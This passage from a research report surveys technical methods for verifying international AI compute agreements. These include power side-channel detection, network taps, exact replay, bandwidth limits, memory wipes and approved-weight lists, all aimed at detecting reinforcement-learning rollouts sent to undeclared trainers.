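A replay requires the training tasks and the policy's weights, which may be the developer's most valuable secret. The simplest protection is to run the replay at the developer's site and let the inspector take away only the results. This could be enough for a regulator with legal powers and a duty of confidentiality.

Rival countries would need more protection. In Cankaya's system overview, devices on the data center's network record hashes of all traffic, and only the hashes leave the site. When the inspector selects some hashes, the operator puts the original data into a sealed computing facility on its own premises. At least three sets of computers process the data, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and a result leaves only if they agree. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally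 less than 1%. The design is still a draft, and several components don't exist yet.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the sealed facility unnecessary. They let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. One existing system takes 803 seconds to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. If proving time grows with the square root of model size, as that system's results suggest, and in proportion to the number of tokens, proving 3,000 rollouts from the worked example would occupy about ten chips for a month. However, the proofs use integers and don't yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

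Customer privacy becomes an issue when a fleet also serves the public, because the inspector has to check that the customer traffic is real. A sealed replay can show which model produced an output and how many tokens it contained without revealing the conversation. Checking the traffic is harder if customers use the policy that is still in training, as with Cursor's frequent updates to Composer. Training and customer traffic then use the same weights, so the inspector has to check which conversations entered the training data.

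### Fleets and records outside the inspector's control

If a separate company owns the fleet, the inspector may have no right to see its logs and invoices. A regulator could require developers to include terms on inspector access and record-keeping in their contracts with inference providers.

If the fleet is in a country that refuses access, the trainer's records may still prove that someone generated the retained rollouts elsewhere. But counting only those rollouts would leave the worked example's total just below the EU's threshold, so the developer would benefit from the missing evidence unless the law required it to document its discarded rollouts.

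Inspectors in the two countries could cooperate without exchanging the data itself. A commenter on Cankaya's draft suggests matching the hashes of data leaving one monitored site with those of data arriving at another. Cankaya calls training across several data centers a "tricky edge case" and expects larger sites to make it less necessary for pretraining, but developers already do it for reinforcement learning. His design hashes groups of network packets, which may change when data passes through cloud storage, so inspectors would need to match hashes of complete weight patches and rollout files instead.

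The link is hardest to audit when one laboratory owns both sites and keeps all the records. Sending hashes to an outside body every day would prevent the laboratory from changing the records later, but the records could have been false from the start. To hide half the rollouts in the worked example, the laboratory would have to find another explanation for about 1.1 million chip-hours. The inspector could test that explanation with random checks of chip time, provided the list of chips was complete.

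Staff can also provide evidence, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple to set up. They caution that the results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Falsifying a split run could require people on both the training and inference teams to keep matching false records.

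## Measurement and limits when the link is not declared

If an operator declares an inference fleet but the inspector knows of no trainer to compare it with, the inspector has no second set of logs to check against the fleet's. The inspector then has to rely on the fleet's electricity use, network traffic and memory contents, and on the operator's account of what the chips were doing.

### Identifying work from one chip's power supply

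The current a chip draws can reveal what kind of work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second, in five-second traces. The chip ran 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting numbers. Of the 930 traces, 510 were of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work.

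A classifier then sorted the traces into these three groups, mainly by how the power fluctuations were spread across frequencies. It was 97% accurate on language models it hadn't seen before, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which mostly moves data through memory and so usually draws less power than the forward and backward passes. Accuracy was still about 95% at 1/256 of the sampling rate, so an inspector wouldn't need such a fast probe.

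Chips also report their own power use, but the operator controls the software that reads those figures. An inspector can own the probe, but someone has to install and guard it. At the same error rate, one round of readings across the worked example's 3,090 rollout chips would give about 100 wrong labels, so the inspector would need repeated readings before accusing anyone. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and the method may work less well on other hardware.

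They also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference, using four evasion strategies. They tested the classifier on each strategy after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training traces for three strategies and 48–88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised detection for the fourth to at least 98%.

### Detecting training from a whole site's power

One meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector for such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In synchronous training, many chips compute together and then exchange data, about once a second. They use more power while computing, so the site's total rises and falls in a rhythm. The detector can follow this rhythm as its speed changes.

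All the site power data came from a simulation. For training, Kimpson and colleagues adapted a published model whose settings come from real measurements. That model didn't cover inference, so they built their own inference model, which they haven't checked against real power data. They also ran experiments on a single Nvidia A100, but those measured the overhead of evasion and didn't test whether a meter can detect training at a real site.

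In the simulation, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Against eight evasion strategies at various strengths, the detector caught at least 95% of runs in 43 of 46 settings. Against the most effective strategy, it caught 27% of five-minute windows, but over a full day of monitoring it caught 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

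### Why a rollout fleet looks like inference

The chips in a fleet that generates rollouts run forward passes and never compute gradients or update weights, so a perfect classifier will correctly label the fleet "inference". If none of the monitored chips is training, the inspector can conclude that any trainer is elsewhere, but can't tell from the label who uses the output.

Neither study included rollouts. In Gargiulo and Kulp's inference tests, the models processed 512-token sequences without generating any text. Generating text depends heavily on moving data through memory, as a weight update does, so the classifier might misclassify some generation as training. Kimpson and colleagues did simulate generation, but for an ordinary service with requests arriving at random times. They warn that large offline jobs, such as bulk evaluations, can have a rhythm like training. Large batches of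 rollouts might therefore cause false alarms too.

A slower rhythm could be more useful for finding rollouts. Cursor's training steps took 5 to 15 minutes, and its fleet then paused for perhaps 30 seconds to load new weights. If a whole site's power dipped this regularly, an inspector would have reason to ask whether the site's model was changing, though maintenance or software updates could also cause regular dips. Kimpson and colleagues' detector would miss this pattern because it looks for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3 seconds.

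Researchers have raised the concern that a declared inference fleet could supply rollouts to a small, undeclared trainer. Measuring power use can't rule this out, so several proposals instead limit or account for what a fleet receives, stores, computes and sends.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Network taps can record fingerprints (hashes) of a site's traffic for the sealed checks described earlier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information into or out of a cluster.

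The design doesn't depend on any processor that both sides must trust, because the operator might worry that the inspector's taps would leak secrets, and the inspector might worry that the operator could tamper with them. Passive splitters copy the light in an optical fiber, so each side can check the same signal with its own equipment. The two sides generate any random numbers together. A gateway also removes signals that fingerprints can't capture, such as information in the timing of messages. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design hasn't yet been tested as a device, and it doesn't cover undeclared computers.

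Taps would be more useful for finding rollouts if the operator had to explain the fleet's output. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that almost everything leaving the monitored machines should be reproducible from what entered them. New weights would have to cross a tap, which would leave a record. If the fleet generated text with undeclared weights, a replay with the declared model could show a mismatch. An inspector could thus discover that a fleet's model was changing every ten minutes, without knowing where the trainer was.

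It is unclear how much of the traffic an operator could explain in practice, because the same connection carries remote logins, file transfers and management data as well as prompts and answers. Under the overview's proposal, the operator could label stretches of traffic and the inspector could check a random sample of the labels. Any traffic left unexplained would weaken the inspector's conclusions.

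### Allowing only approved weights

An inspector could also compare the fleet's output with a list of approved models. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting chips to running models that an international authority has approved. If the restriction covered a large share of the world's AI chips, it would give countries more confidence that nobody was running unapproved models. In the system overview, a model might have to pass a standard set of evaluations before it joined the list.

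This would affect reinforcement learning, because each update creates a new set of weights. The fleet in the worked example loads about 4,300 versions in a month. If the list contained only the starting model, every later version would break the rule.

The inspector would need exact replay to detect changes as small as a single update. The method Cankaya tested doesn't require the operator to change its inference software.

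Even an exact replay can't identify rollouts generated by an approved model whose weights stay fixed, because the replay would match the output whether it went to a customer or into another model's training data. An inspector would need other evidence of the output's purpose, such as the receiving company's records.

Approved lists would burden legitimate services whose models change often. Cursor trains Composer on customer sessions in cycles of about five hours. If each cycle produced a release, Cursor would need approval for about 1,750 versions a year. If approval took a week, each version would be more than 30 cycles old by the time customers could use it. A company that trains a separate version for each customer would have a similar problem.

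A regulator could let such companies register each version immediately and test only a sample of versions later. That would cause much less delay, but changing the weights would no longer be a violation in itself. The inspector would have to examine how often the weights changed and what data the developer used to train them.

### Dividing work into small compartments

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test that doesn't require the inspector to see a model or its output. Reuter and colleagues argue that inference naturally divides into small, separate jobs, while frontier training doesn't. A workload passes if the data center can prove that the workload consists only of such jobs.

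The proof caps each job's input, output and compute, and fixes the model's weights and software in advance. The operator must show that each output can be reproduced from its own small input, the fixed model and a limited amount of compute. A million-token prompt takes up about 2 megabytes, while reproducing the result of training on a trillion tokens would require about a million times as much data.

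This could reveal a policy that keeps changing. If the operator replaced the fixed weights, the inspector would see a new commitment. If the operator treated each weight update as part of a job's input, the input would probably be too large. In the Pluralis run, the median patch was 82 megabytes, about 40 times the size of a million-token prompt.

Reuter and colleagues argue that a data center couldn't pass the test while carrying out a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to do so. But a rollout from fixed weights is a small, separate job, so it would pass like any other inference. The test therefore protects better against training inside the declared site than against training done elsewhere with the site's output.

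### Limiting bandwidth

Bandwidth limits are simpler because the inspector checks only how much data moves. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested them on two machines with two Nvidia A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second and image generation reached about 700.

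They suggest a limit of 1 megabyte per second for this setup, which would make ordinary training across the machines impractically slow. Their alarm also detected a form of training designed to communicate much less. But the monitor ran on the operator's own machines, so an inspector would need a more secure version.

The right limit depends on the size of the machines. For DeepSeek-R1 on a 72-chip machine, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that inference needs about 1.4 megabytes per second and training about 260,000. Their 1-megabyte limit would therefore be too low for inference on this machine, but the two figures are still very far apart.

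The bandwidth limits weren't tested on reinforcement learning and might not work against it. A rollout fleet needs far less bandwidth than training that exchanges gradients, and no one can tell from the amount of traffic which model the fleet is running.

Loading a model briefly exceeds the limit even when the operator is only serving customers, so the rule needs an exception. One option is to send new weights through a server that the inspector trusts, which checks that they are allowed before passing them on. For rollouts, this check could be more useful than the limit itself because it could reveal more about weight changes, provided it covered small updates as well as full copies.

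Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines limits with a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen group of chips. The inspector wouldn't have to read the traffic or replay any outputs. Random routing makes it harder to split one training calculation across several groups, but it would restrict rollouts less because they are already separate requests.

### Wiping memory

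Periodic memory wipes could stop a fleet from keeping unapproved weights. After each wipe, the operator would reload only approved models and software. The inspector would need proof that the machine had erased everything else.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes tests of one such proof by the engineering company Amodo Design. The inspector sends the machine a starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate enough values to fill its memory. Most values depend on many earlier ones, so they take a long time to recalculate. The inspector then asks for values at random locations and allows very little time for each answer. The machine can answer in time only if it has stored the values, which leaves no room for other data.

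For ordinary memory, Amodo Design assumed a time limit of one millisecond. Its processor could calculate about 40,900 values in that time, so the team designed the test to require at least 65,536 calculations to replace a missing value.

Based on tests with smaller systems, the company estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without disks and could take more than 24 hours with 15 terabytes of disks. The disk in the test had an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 when the team filled it. Some memory must also stay unwiped to keep the machine running. samdorey expects this to be less than 1 gibibyte, but reaching that target will take more work.

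Wipes are most useful together with bandwidth limits. The amount of new data a machine can hold is at most

incoming data rate × time since the last wipe

A link running at 1 megabyte per second carries about 86 gigabytes in a day or 3.6 gigabytes in an hour. A fleet that needed an unapproved policy would have to receive it again after every wipe, which would give the inspector another chance to notice the transfer. But weight updates can be small, so infrequent wipes would have little effect.

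Frequent wipes would also disrupt legitimate services. A 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of a machine's time if done once a day and 14% if done every five hours. Keeping disks outside the monitored machines would avoid the longest delays, but the operator would need a fast, trusted way to reload approved models.

### Accounting for nearly all the compute

An inspector could also ask the operator to prove that declared work used nearly all the fleet's capacity. As with the register Scher and Thiergart propose, the inspector would re-run a sample of that work to check how much chip time it needed. If the total for all declared work fell far short of the fleet's capacity, the remaining chip time was either idle or spent on undeclared work.

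This could reveal rollouts that were missing from the operator's records. If declared work accounted for 95% of a 10,000-chip fleet, the other 5% would equal 500 chips, fewer than the roughly 3,090 needed for the worked example's rollouts. The inspector would still have to check that the work declared as customer service didn't include rollouts.

Counting operations alone wouldn't work well, because at the worked example's 10% utilization, even a complete record of declared operations would leave 90% of the chips' theoretical capacity unexplained. An operator could fill the gap with extra calculations that the inspector could check, but these might slow down service to customers.

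Accounting for memory may be more practical. *Notes on software-based compute usage verification* credits Luke Marks and Daniel Reuter with the idea of memory exhaustion, in which the operator would fill spare memory with data the inspector could check, leaving little room for an undeclared model. This resembles a memory wipe but could continue while the fleet was serving customers. The note is, by its own description, unpolished and may contain major errors, so it is a starting point for research and does not establish that the method works.

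### Plan A and the disagreement over feasibility

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, recommends combining many of these measures. The Japanese site TIMEWELL dates its release to July 9, 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China would act to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its verification proposals would have operators remove the fastest connections between racks of chips, limit the remaining connections and periodically wipe memory. Inspectors would tap the traffic and replay samples of it with approved software and weights.

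A 2026 assessment, whose author claims no special expertise, examined whether these measures could slow training 1,000-fold without greatly slowing inference. It concluded that limits and memory wipes could be powerful together, but that current wipes take too long and leave too much memory unwiped. It also argued that replay alone isn't enough, because the inspector needs a rule for deciding whether the replayed program is training. A contributor to Plan A replied that the approved list provides this rule and that limits on incoming data matter because new weights could arrive that way.

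Researchers also disagree about how hard exact replay would be across a whole data center. One critic of the system overview argued that a single unpredictable component could prevent exact replay, and that any software update might introduce one. In the discussion of Plan A, another commenter replied that DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already use predictable software for production training. Thinking Machines reported a slowdown of 5%. Cankaya's results suggest that some inference systems can be replayed without switching to such software, but they don't show that every part of a large, frequently updated fleet would be equally easy to replay.

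The assessment's author was more optimistic about zero-knowledge proofs than many experts. In the author's small tests, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation, but an operator that used 0.1% of its compute on proofs could check about one token in a billion. Specialists consulted by the Plan A contributor said the overhead could be another 10,000 times higher for a typical long context, though better methods were on the way.

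Another analysis was initially more pessimistic about inference verification in general. It concluded that existing prototypes would probably do little to slow training, especially reinforcement learning. Its author wanted at least one of three improvements: proof that declared work used more than 95% of computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or replay that left less than 0.01% of output capacity open to unexplained data. The author first wrote that none of these was obviously feasible at short notice, but added after more research and discussion that developing them quickly did seem feasible, and that replay and proof of memory were probably workable.

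The published tests partially support this revised view. Exact replay has worked on small models, but Amodo Design's estimate of 43 minutes is still much longer than a few minutes. The bandwidth experiment used four chips and didn't include reinforcement learning. These tests make a working system more plausible, but none shows that an inspector could account for 95% of a large commercial fleet.

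How strict the checks need to be depends on how much compute is outside the monitored system. The pessimistic analysis used 5% as an example of that share, while Plan A gives 0.1% as the optimistic end of its estimate. If only 0.1% of the world's compute were unmonitored, leaving 5% of the monitored chips' work unexplained would create a gap about 50 times as large as the unmonitored share. Better tracking of chips would therefore make precise accounting more important.

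### Looking for the trainer

Inspectors can also search for the trainer directly. MIRI proposes that countries locate and track nearly all existing AI chips when an agreement begins. Researchers who reported secret work would receive rewards and legal protection. The United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion.

In the worked example, the updates take about 770 H100-like chips for a month. That is about 48 times MIRI's registration limit of 16, so a site of this size would have to register. MIRI expects whistleblowers to be especially effective against training spread over tens of thousands of small sites, because so many technicians would be involved. A single training site would need far fewer people, so inspectors would depend more on chip records and inspections. Repeated weight changes or unexplained output at the declared fleet could give them grounds to request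 an inspection, and they could use the fleet's traffic records to work out where to look.
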